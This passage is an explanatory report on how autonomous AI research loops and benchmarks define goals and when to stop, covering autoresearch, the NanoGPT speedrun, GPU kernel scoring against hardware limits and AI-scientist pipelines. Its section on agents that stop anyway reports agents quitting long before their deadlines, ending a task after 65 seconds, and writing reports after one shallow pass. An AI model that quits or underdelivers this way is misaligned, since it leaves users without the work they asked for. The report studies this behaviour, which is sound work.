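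The changes included adding a missing scaling factor to the model's attention mechanism and adjusting two optimizer settings. Verdent thinks a human researcher would eventually have tried everything the agent found. That seems fair, and it's also a reason to take the result seriously, because Karpathy is an expert who had written the code himself, and the agent still found an 11% speedup in it without help.

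Other people's runs have also produced gains. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model trained on company data and got a 19% gain from 37 experiments. The nine agents in *AutoScientists* lowered val_bpb from 0.998 to 0.9777 in 75 experiments over 6.4 hours, with seven improvements. *AutoScientists* also reports that val_bpb varies with a standard deviation of about 0.001 when only the random starting point changes, so some of the smallest gains in any such run may be luck.

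In the two-day run, the agent averaged 35 experiments, or about three hours, for each improvement it kept. A person watching might have given up during one of the longer gaps between improvements, but the agent had no instruction to take the gaps into account.

### Why the loop can't accept a temporary loss

A change survives only if it lowers val_bpb at once, by itself. This causes trouble when two changes help only in combination. In an invented example, the best val_bpb so far is 0.980:

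| Change | val_bpb | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model deeper | 0.983 | revert |
| Raise the learning rate | 0.982 | revert |
| Do both | 0.975 | keep |

The agent tries the deeper model, gets a worse score and restores the old code. It then tests the higher learning rate on the old model and reverts that as well. It can still reach 0.975, because one edit may contain several changes and the agent can remember what it tried earlier. But it has to propose combining two changes that each made the score worse on their own. Testing every pair from 30 possible changes would take 36 hours, because there are 435 pairs.

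FunSearch and AlphaEvolve partly avoid this problem, because they can still build new programs from a stored one with a middling score. In such a system, the deeper model would have some chance of later being tried with the higher learning rate.

Two papers describe the same weakness in loops that keep only one version. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent compared each experiment with the current champion. According to the paper, this comparison was convenient, but it "structurally imposes greedy hill-climbing" and affected the kinds of hypotheses the agent proposed. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration* found that an agent using linear trial and error on Karpathy's task struggled to escape local optima once it had used up the obvious adjustments.

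In exchange, the loop suits a run with no planned end. The saved code is always the best version so far, so the human can stop at any moment and lose at most one experiment.

### A floor that nobody knows

When val_bpb stops falling, the agent may be stuck, or there may be little left to gain. To tell these apart, someone would have to know how low the number can go.

It can't go to zero on fresh text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Information theory splits a model's average cost into two parts:

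expected bits per byte = H + D

H is the entropy of the text, the bits per byte that would remain even for a predictor that knew the true probability of every continuation. D is the extra bits per byte that arise because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Better training can reduce only D, and D is never negative, so H is a floor for val_bpb and −H is the ceiling on the score.

The evaluator measures only the sum. If H for this text were 0.6, a model at 0.9697 would have headroom of about 0.37. If H were 0.9, the headroom would be 0.07, and the agent would see the same output. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English passages and estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. He used a simplified alphabet of 27 symbols, so the figures are only a rough guide to web text, and the range is too wide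 to be useful here. Kissing numbers have proven upper bounds, but web text has no agreed mathematical description from which anyone could prove a similar limit. H can be no higher than the score a model achieves, but that score gives little indication of how much lower H might be.

H also depends on the text. Karpathy advises people with small computers to switch to TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, because it has much less entropy and a small model can handle it. A val_bpb measured on TinyStories can't be compared with one measured on web text.

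In practice, the limit on compute matters sooner. Each training run gets only five minutes on one graphics card, so the lowest val_bpb the agent can reach must be well above the entropy of the text. Nobody knows that lowest value either. Training for longer would lower val_bpb, but it would not show how close the agent had come to the best possible five-minute result.

A user who needs a model at 0.97 can still set that as a target and stop there without knowing the floor, H. But without knowing H, the user can't follow the natural rule of stopping when the remaining possible improvement is too small to matter.

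### Agents that stop anyway

Karpathy probably put the instruction never to stop in capital letters because agents don't keep going by themselves. He has said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, doesn't work with autoresearch. Verdent says this is because Codex doesn't follow the instruction. *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating*, a post by the AI chip company Cerebras, attributes the problem to the command that starts Codex, which runs once and exits. Cerebras got around this with a short script that restarts Codex each time it exits. Changing the wording of `program.md` would not have worked, because Codex can't read the file after it has exited.

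*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 to maximize a small language model's score on a test, for example in mathematics or medicine. Many finished far earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex took 53 minutes on average at its medium reasoning setting, scoring 13.8%, and 99 minutes at high, scoring 17.8%. Rank and colleagues also tried a twenty-hour limit, but abandoned the experiment because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

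Some of these agents may have had good reason to stop. Claude Opus 4.5's results levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max's were still improving at ten. Agents that worked longer within the same software generally scored higher, but this may only be because more capable models find more to do.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that, according to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, someone prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. The paper's own two agents, which worked on unpublished research questions, both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent, although they could check the budget at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. The other had ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed course after that, although 110 hours remained.

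*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports the most extreme case. An agent running qwen3.7-max wrote down a hypothesis, said it was ready for its next instruction and ended a research task after 65 seconds. The agent had no result that could meet a standard, so this isn't satisficing in Simon's sense.

More recent models use more of the time allowed, though they differ a good deal. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours and no pass mark. Scores run from 0% for the starting solution to 100% for an estimate of the best attainable result.

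| Model | Share of time used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 86% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% | 12.4% |
| Inkling | 8% | 1.1% |

Only 9% of attempts reached the time limit, so the agents mostly chose when to finish. When Cole and colleagues shortened the limit in steps, down to 1/128 of the original, Fable 5.2 still used 82% to 88% of the time available. It seems to plan its work more around the deadline than around the task.

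They tested this directly by telling Opus 5.5 it had either four hours or eight. With the longer limit, it scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges, even though about four in five of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. None of the four-hour runs reached the limit. Opus had worked less because it believed it had less time. Autoresearch has no deadline for the whole run, so it's hard to predict from these tests how long an agent that paces itself by its deadline would continue.

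### Where the persistence comes from

Karpathy tends to blame the instructions when agents fall short. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, he calls such failures a "skill issue", meaning that the agent is capable but the user hasn't written good enough instructions or given it a good enough memory. The Opus 5.5 result partly supports him, since changing one number in the prompt changed how hard the agent worked.

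An instruction that keeps one model working all night may have little effect on another, though. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 were prompted to use all twelve hours but on average used far less. On OWE-Bench, GLM-5.3 spent the same number of hours on the aircraft task whether it had eight available or sixteen.

Persistence in these systems therefore comes from the model's training, the instructions, the software that restarts the agent, and sometimes a person typing "continue". *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) observes that purpose-built research loops make it hard to separate what the surrounding software contributes from what the agent can do. The loops also make it hard to tell how much of the persistence comes from the agent. A run of 700 experiments is good evidence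 that the whole system keeps going, but weak evidence that the model would do so on its own. Someone auditing a run should check for both a restart script and an instruction to keep going, because either can be present without the other.

Pushing an agent to continue also doesn't guarantee that it will find anything better. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that settled on the first defensible idea and wrote their report after one shallow pass. An outside program stopped them from finishing and sent them back to work. In one run, the agent then searched longer but still ended with the baseline as its answer.

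## Deciding what to hold fixed: optimizers of GPU code and training speed

Autoresearch gives every experiment five minutes of training and looks for the model with the lowest val_bpb (validation bits per byte). A user could instead set a target val_bpb and look for the shortest training time that reaches it. Either way, the user fixes one quantity and the system optimizes the other. The same choice arises in optimizing GPU code, where systems usually fix the answer that the code must compute and minimize its running time. Unlike val_bpb, running time has a floor that the user can estimate from the chip's specifications.

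### Fixed time or fixed quality

The same gain can look quite different in the two set-ups. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the company's research system lowered val_bpb on a version of the autoresearch task from 0.9372 to 0.9109, a reduction of 2.8%. Recursive also states the gain as a 1.3x speedup, because the new training script reaches the old val_bpb in about 77% of the time. The speedup is easier for most people to value because they can convert it into savings on GPU rental costs.

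When the user fixes the quality, a model that exceeds the requirement scores no higher, so the search shortens training until the model only just passes. If the user fixes the time instead, finishing early doesn't improve the score, so the search tries to use the spare seconds.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest fixed the time allowed for training and evaluation. Under the rules in *Record submissions*, entrants had ten minutes to train a model on eight H100s and another ten to evaluate it, and the lowest val_bpb won. Without the evaluation limit, they could have moved computation from training into evaluation. A new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, which kept out trivial gains. The contest was set to close on 30 April 2026, and no score would end it earlier.

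### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun holds model quality fixed and measures training time. Entrants train a small language model on eight H100s, and the record goes to the script that reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text fastest. The loss is the average negative log-probability per token in nats, so a model that just passes assigns the correct next token a geometric mean probability of e^(−3.28), or about 3.8%. Because the loss varies from run to run, entrants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28.

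The 3.28 target comes from Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes to reach it, according to the contest's page (reproduced as it stood in early 2025 in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*). The organizers therefore took the required quality from the baseline rather than from a use someone had for a model at that level. The page gives the official goal as "gotta go fast" and sets no required time.

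| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | New optimizer, Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Longer passages, faster attention code |
| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | Smaller batches |
| Before late October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | Many changes, including a large table of word sequences |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a lookup table |

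*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) announced the last run on 28 October 2026 and lists the records that led up to it. That run is about 400 times as fast as the first. From January 2025 until the record time reached 67.6 seconds, no single record cut the time by more than 8.1%, and many cut it by less than 1%. The next two records cut it by 41% and 83%.

As with kissing numbers, slow progress in the NanoGPT speedrun didn't mean that the limit was close. The discussion in *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* mentions an impression that the contest had saturated after a 15-fold improvement in about eight months, but the record time then fell by another fifth.

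Brunborg's gain came from using the CPUs, which earlier entrants had left mostly idle. The CPUs process 37 billion tokens of training text to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

The early 2025 rules fix the GPUs, the loss, and the streams of training and validation tokens; beyond that, "anything and everything is fair game". The organizers treated a 2.77-minute run as outside the rules because it used a different tokenizer, but they had no such rule about the CPUs. A search for speed will eventually use anything the rules leave open, so choosing what to fix needs as much thought as choosing the score.

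The hints also change what a loss of 3.28 means. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear only a few times in the table's source text. A model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on such passages, and Brunborg's has 0.03 to 0.19. Brunborg adds that most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases. The contest fixes only the average loss, so every token that a hint makes easier to predict allows a worse prediction elsewhere. The 45-minute model and the 6.7-second model have the same loss but probably differ quite a bit in other respects.

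Some earlier records did carry over to larger models. When the organizers scaled the October 2024 script up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the corresponding GPT-2 model on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233 of computing, compared with $576 for Karpathy's script.

### Agents on the speedrun

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the contest's first 21 records into 19 tasks for agents. Each task starts from one record's script, and the agent tries to match the next record. It can test up to 20 scripts for an hour each. In some versions it also gets a hint about what the human entrant changed, as pseudocode, a description or a short paper. The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

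fraction recovered = (*t*₁ − *t*ₐ) / (*t*₁ − *t*₂)

Here *t*₁ is the time of the starting record, *t*₂ the time of the next human record and *t*ₐ the agent's time. In November 2024 the record fell from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. An agent that cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 6.5 would score 0.7 / 2.17, or 32%. An agent that beat the next human record would score more than 100%, so the scale has no upper limit. But each task now has a natural target, matching that record, which the contest lacks.

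Without hints, none of the four models recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with hints, recovering about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three kinds of hint. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried changes it couldn't implement without bugs. When o3-mini had to build on its own scripts instead of the human ones, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third.

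Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents setting records on another track of the contest by May 2026. This track fixes the model, the data and the loss, and counts training steps instead of seconds. Entrants can change only the optimizer and related settings, so they gain nothing from faster GPU code. Over two weeks and about 10,000 training runs, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps and Codex with GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, against a human record of 2,990. Both relied heavily on published human ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

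The staff intervened about 100 times, and one early intervention concerned the goal. The task was meant to have no fixed target, and the written instructions were to keep improving on each new record. The agents overlooked this and worked as if beating 3,500 steps were enough, until someone repeated the instruction.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment, with 153 runs by 18 models. The best result in the company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* is from Claude Fable 5, which reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 after more than a week in total. Prime Intellect scores each result by the share of the gap it closes between a baseline of 3,290 steps and the human record, which by then was 2,600. Fable 5 closed 564 of the 690 steps, or 81.7%. Measured against the human record from May, the same script would have scored 188%.

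A record is a convenient reference point, but it changes whenever someone beats it. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, suggests using speedruns to train models as well as test them, rewarding a model each time it beats the last record.

AI companies run tests of this kind on their own models. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's internal test of automated AI research has the agent optimize a model on a CPU node, while OpenAI uses the main speedrun track with a single H100 for less than a day. As with autoresearch, the results can't be compared directly because the machines differ, and even a speedup depends on how well tuned the starting code already was.

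### GPU kernels and speedup over a baseline

A GPU kernel is a program that carries out one operation, or a few combined operations, on a graphics chip by splitting the work among thousands of threads. Training or running a language model consists largely of calling kernels repeatedly, so faster kernels save time, electricity and money. AlphaEvolve, for example, produced faster matrix multiplication code for Gemini.

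Kernel optimizers hold the output fixed. A gate runs each candidate on random inputs and compares its output with that of a reference program, within some tolerance. *KernelBench* (2025), a widely used test of how well language models write kernels, combines this gate with speed in a measure called fast_p:

fast_p = (problems with a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast as the baseline) / (all problems)

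Suppose a model writes kernels for five problems. Four are correct and run 0.8, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4 times as fast as the baseline. The fifth runs six times as fast but gives wrong answers, so it never counts.

| *p* | Kernels that pass | fast_p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% |

Each value of *p* sets a target for every problem. At *p* = 2, a kernel that is 2.1 times as fast counts as much as one that is ten times as fast. Whoever reports the results can raise *p* as models improve, or set it below 1. *KernelBench* recommends lower values for training, because PyTorch, the standard software for machine learning, already has well-tuned kernels, and reaching even a fraction of their speed is useful.

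Models initially scored low on this measure. *AutoSci* (2026) summarizes the 2025 results, in which each model had one attempt per problem. DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch on 12% of the single operations and 36% of the short sequences of operations. The best model beat PyTorch on 12% of the whole model architectures. Ten rounds of feedback raised DeepSeek-R1's score on the short sequences from 36% to 72%.

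All these figures depend on the choice of baseline. PyTorch's default mode, called eager mode, runs operations one at a time and writes every intermediate result to memory. Suppose a program applies three simple operations in a row to a 34-megabyte matrix. Eager mode reads and writes the matrix three times, moving 201 megabytes in all. A fused kernel, which does all three operations in one pass, reads and writes it once, moving 67 megabytes. If memory traffic determines the running time, the fused kernel is three times as fast.

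PyTorch's own compiler can often do this fusion automatically, so the same kernel might be three times as fast as eager PyTorch but no faster than compiled PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that models could beat eager mode where fusion saved memory traffic, but rarely beat the compiler on operations limited by arithmetic speed. *FastKernels* (2026) instead compares new kernels with the ones that production software already uses to run language models.

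A better baseline makes the speedup more meaningful to a buyer, but the speedup still doesn't measure how much improvement remains. A kernel that is three times as fast as its baseline might be close to the fastest possible, or it might have most of its improvement still to come.

### The shortest time the hardware allows

For many kernels, someone can estimate how much improvement is left. A chip has a peak rate of arithmetic and a peak rate at which it moves data to and from its main memory. A kernel has to do a certain number of operations and move a certain number of bytes. The chip can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the minimum:

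shortest time = max(operations / peak rate, bytes / bandwidth)

Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in half precision (two bytes per number) takes about 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion, operations. The result has 4096² entries, and each needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. The SXM version of Nvidia's H100 has a specified peak of about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.139 milliseconds.

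The kernel must also read two matrices and write one, each about 33.6 megabytes, for a total of about 101 megabytes. At the H100's bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes 0.030 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.139 milliseconds, so it sets the limit, and the product is compute-bound. Adding the same two matrices would move just as many bytes but need only 17 million operations, so it would be memory-bound, with a limit of 0.030 milliseconds.

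Nvidia also advertises a rate about twice as high for the H100, but it applies only to matrices in which half the entries in each small group are zero. Someone who used that figure for an ordinary matrix would calculate a minimum time of 0.07 milliseconds and wrongly conclude that even an excellent kernel ran at less than half the possible speed.

Even with the right figures, the limit can be a time that no kernel can reach. Chips slow down when they get hot or draw too much power. At 80% of its peak rate, the H100 would need 0.174 milliseconds for the product above. The formula also assumes that the kernel reads each input from main memory only once, but the chip's fast memory may be too small to hold everything the kernel will need again. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement that accounts for this by modelling the size of the on-chip memory.

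A kernel can also beat the limit without cheating. Lin and colleagues note that their calculation uses only the shapes of the matrices, so it misses repeated or structured values that would let a kernel skip work. The formula also counts the operations of one particular method, and other methods can need fewer. The 1969 matrix algorithm that AlphaEvolve improved on splits each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block products instead of eight. Applying it once would lower the arithmetic limit from 0.139 to about 0.122 milliseconds, ignoring the extra additions.

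The speed limit also depends on precision, because an H100 does eight-bit arithmetic at twice the half-precision rate. Someone has to decide whether a less precise result still counts as the same answer, so the tolerance in the gate helps determine the limit.

Within these margins, the limit shows how much faster a kernel could still become, which a speedup over PyTorch does not. *SOLAR* (2026), named after an Nvidia tool that calculates the limit automatically, compares the limit with eager PyTorch's running times on the KernelBench problems. In geometric means, PyTorch takes 4.3 times the minimum time on single operations, 21.6 times on short sequences and 54.6 times on whole architectures. On a typical single operation, no kernel can therefore clear a bar of *p* = 5, which requires running more than five times as fast as PyTorch. On a typical whole architecture, a kernel that just cleared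 that bar could still become about 11 times faster.

An agent needs this information as much as an auditor does. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, point out that profiling shows an agent where its current kernel spends time, but not whether a different design would be much faster. They tested agents on 59 KernelBench problems. With a simplified programming language, GPT-5-mini produced kernels 1.27 times as fast as PyTorch. When it also used the hardware limit to estimate the headroom and choose what to try next, its kernels were 1.56 times as fast. An agent can also use the limit to decide when to stop.

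### Scoring a kernel against the limit

SOL-ExecBench puts the limit into the score itself. Its name refers to the "speed of light", engineers' slang for the fastest that hardware can go. Lin and colleagues took 235 problems from 124 AI models and calculated the limit for each on Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100. If *T* is the kernel's running time, *B* the baseline's and *L* the limit, the score is

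S = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A kernel that gives wrong answers scores 0. With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, the scores look like this:

| Running time (microseconds) | Speedup over baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
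| 50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The score rises faster as the kernel approaches the limit. Cutting the runtime from 150 microseconds to 140 adds 0.02, while cutting it from 60 to 50 adds 0.17. Either improvement saves ten seconds a day for a user who runs the kernel a million times daily. The formula gives the largest rewards for the last and probably hardest gains, so a known ceiling doesn't by itself encourage anyone to settle for a score below it.

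Lin and colleagues regard a problem as solved and stop evaluating new submissions when the baseline itself gets close to the limit, though they don't give a figure for how close it must be. This rule removes a problem from the benchmark but doesn't end an agent's run, and it takes effect only after a nearly perfect kernel has become the baseline.

They also tested whether speedup indicates how much faster a kernel could still run. Across their workloads, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation (0.10) with the kernel's distance from the limit. Some kernels ran ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum possible time. Among kernels with a speedup of 3, some had closed less than a fifth of the gap to the limit and others more than four fifths.

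By contrast, the score had a correlation of 0.98 with the share of the gap closed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula guarantees a high correlation. With PyTorch as the baseline, a kernel that has closed a share *h* of the gap scores 1 / (2 − *h*).

A score of 1 keeps the same meaning when the baseline changes, but 0.5 always marks the current baseline. Lin and colleagues had agents optimize all 235 problems, and the median score was 0.732 with PyTorch as the baseline. They then made the agents' solutions the new baselines. In the example above, a kernel that takes 68.3 microseconds scores 0.732, but it scores 0.5 once it becomes the baseline. A score must therefore be reported with its baseline.

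### Cursor's 235 kernels

The coding-tool company Cursor ran a multi-agent system on the same problems for three weeks, using 27 B200 GPUs. A planner agent assigned work to the other agents and reassigned it based on their measured results. Lin, Modi and colleagues report in *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* that the system beat the baseline on 149 problems and more than doubled the speed on 45. The geometric mean speedup was 1.38.

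The median score was 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 stood for PyTorch code that an agent had already optimized, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.732. By the formula, a kernel that scores 0.56 has closed about a fifth of the remaining gap. The team concluded that there was significant room for improvement and that more GPUs would help. The 38% speedup in the headline doesn't show the gap or the need for more work.

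Two of the kernels show how different an impression a speedup and a score can give. One, for a version of the attention operation, was 84% faster than its baseline and scored 0.97, so little of the gap was left. Another, for a layer that uses four-bit numbers, was 39% faster but scored only 0.58, about the lowest score the formula allows for that speedup, even if the limit is zero. If that speedup and score came from a single workload, the kernel would still be taking more than ten times the limit.

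On ordinary matrix multiplication, the system's kernel reached 86% of the speed of Nvidia's hand-tuned library, though it was up to 9% faster than the library on some small matrices.

Reaching the limit on one kernel may barely speed up the program that uses it. The attention operation takes 2% to 5% of the time a language model spends reading a prompt, so even an instantaneous kernel would save at most 5%. When the team put their kernel into a working system, the first word of the answer arrived 3% faster. That is slightly more than an 84% gain on 5% of the work should give, so some of it may be measurement error.

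The limit also depends on where one kernel ends and the next begins. If one kernel writes a 34-megabyte matrix and the next reads it back, the write and read together take at least 0.020 milliseconds on an H100, and each kernel's limit includes its share of that time. A single kernel that did both jobs could keep the data on the chip and avoid some or all of that time. Two kernels that each score 1 can therefore still be slower than one combined kernel, but an agent can find that improvement only if the user hasn't fixed the boundary between them.

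## Setting a goal when no single number captures the research: AI-scientist pipelines

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the kernel optimizers depend on an evaluator that returns a number for each candidate. Nobody knows how to write such an evaluator for a research paper, a hypothesis or an explanation, and experts often disagree about which papers are good. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same submissions. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Systems that automate whole research projects therefore use substitutes for a score, such as a simulated peer reviewer or a tournament between hypotheses.

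### The AI Scientist and its four stages

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university partners, takes a broad topic and returns a finished machine learning paper. The first version, from 2024, started from code that people had written for each topic. It rated its ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, then ran up to five experiments, one after another. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which writes its code from scratch and searches a tree of experiments. Each node in the tree is an experiment script with its results. The system picks several nodes at a time, and a language model repairs the scripts that crashed and tries to improve the others.

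AlphaEvolve uses the score to decide which programs to build on. The AI Scientist has a language model make that choice, based on performance figures, how training progressed and the quality of the plots. Its experiments produce numbers, such as test accuracy, but no single number measures how well the research is going.

The search has four stages, each with its own tree. The best node of one stage becomes the starting point of the next.

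| Stage | Work | What ends it | Node limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build a prototype | The prototype runs | 21 |
| 2 | Tune the settings | Training curves converge and the code runs on at least two datasets | 12 |
| 3 | Carry out the research plan | The budget runs out | 12 |
| 4 | Remove parts to see which ones matter | The budget runs out | 12 |

Stages 1 and 2 end when they reach a target result, or sooner if they hit the node limit. Stages 3 and 4 end only when their budget runs out. The designers defined what counts as enough for the preparatory engineering, where a working prototype is easy to recognize, but not for the research itself. If the experiments in stage 3 finish much faster than the time allowed, the system suggests making them more complex instead of ending the stage early. Each experiment can take up to an hour, and a whole paper up to 15 hours.

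### An automated reviewer

Once the paper is written, the Automated Reviewer grades it. A language model writes five reviews using the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as committee chair and decides whether to accept the paper. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewer on papers whose real decisions were public. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers it rejects. The reviewer scored 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to have been in the model's training data. Human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment also scored 66% when compared with one another.

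The two figures match, but the errors go in opposite directions:

| Reviewer | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17% | 52% |
| Automated | 52% | 17% |

Suppose a pipeline writes 100 papers, and a conference would accept ten of them. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would pass about eight of the ten and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of the papers it passed would be good enough for the conference. Human reviewers would pass about five of the ten and 15 of the other 90, so 24% of the papers they passed would be good enough. A pipeline that stopped at the first paper to pass the Automated Reviewer would therefore usually stop at one that wasn't good enough.

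A lenient reviewer can still help compare versions of the system. Lu and colleagues found that average grades rose with newer language models and with more experiments per paper. That trend supports devoting more resources to each paper, but it doesn't show when a paper is finished.

### The peer-review trial

The team also submitted three papers to human reviewers at a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organizers beforehand. That paper tested a method for helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the method didn't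 work.

Nobody edited the papers, but people chose three ideas from about forty, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each. Yamada and colleagues say the trial tested whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

That was a low bar, since the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had had a 70% chance, at least one would have been accepted 97% of the time, and on average about two would have been. The team checked the accepted paper and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could make its results unreliable. They judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

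Unlike a rising average grade, acceptance provides a level that counts as enough, but the organizers set that level and it applies to one paper at a time. For the programme as a whole, Jeff Clune, one of the project's senior researchers, hopes for "an open-ended process of endless scientific discovery" in which each discovery builds on earlier ones (UBC, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026).

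### Ranking hypotheses by tournament

Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses and research plans, mainly in biomedicine, and leaves the experiments to people. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe a group of language model agents that generate, criticize and refine hypotheses. One agent compares hypotheses in pairs, often by simulating a debate between scientists, and picks a winner. The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players, which starts at 1200.

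*SciArena* (2025), which ranks language models in a similar way, gives the standard formulas. If hypotheses *i* and *j* have ratings *Rᵢ* and *Rⱼ*, the expected result for *i* is

Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

and its rating after the match is

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ + K(Sᵢ − Eᵢ)

Here *Sᵢ* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how much one match can change a rating. Suppose *K* is 32 and a new hypothesis rated 1200 is matched against one rated 1400, which gives it an expected result of 0.24. If it wins, its rating rises by 24 points and its opponent's falls by 24. If it loses, its rating drops by 8.

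With the same *K* for both sides, the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up. The average rating therefore stays at 1200, whether the hypotheses are brilliant or useless. As in FunSearch's selection formula, only the gaps matter. The scale also has no top, as a hypothesis that keeps meeting opponents fixed at 1200 illustrates:

| Share of matches won | Rating at which it settles |
|---|---|
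| 50% | 1200 |
| 75% | 1391 |
| 90% | 1582 |
| 99% | 1998 |
| 100% | Never settles |

A hypothesis that always wins keeps gaining points, in smaller and smaller steps. No rating means "finished", because a rating of 1582, for example, shows only that a hypothesis usually beats the others in its tournament. If stronger rivals enter, its rating can fall even though nobody has learned anything new about whether it is true.

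Ratings can still show progress within a tournament. Across 203 research goals, Gottweis and colleagues found that later hypotheses in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones, with no sign of levelling off. The judge model's comparisons evidently favoured the later hypotheses. But because the rating scale has no maximum, it can't show how much further the hypotheses could improve, and the run needs another way to end. A supervisor agent decides whether the computation has reached a "terminal state", using statistics such as the number of hypotheses awaiting review and the progress of the tournament.

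A user could give the ratings a fixed reference point. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) compares generated hypotheses with the abstract of a real published paper and tracks the difference in ratings. Gottweis and colleagues entered experts' own best guesses in the tournament for 15 research goals, and the co-scientist's hypotheses eventually rated higher. A user could set a target of 191 points above the expert's guess, which corresponds to winning three out of four matches against it, though this target would be only as reliable as the judge that decides the matches.

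The evidence on the judge is mixed. For 11 of those goals, experts ranked outputs from the co-scientist and three other systems without knowing which was which. The co-scientist's average rank was 2.36, the best of the four, but random ordering would give an average of 2.5. The laboratory results are more impressive. The co-scientist's top-ranked explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria was one that researchers had already confirmed but not yet published.

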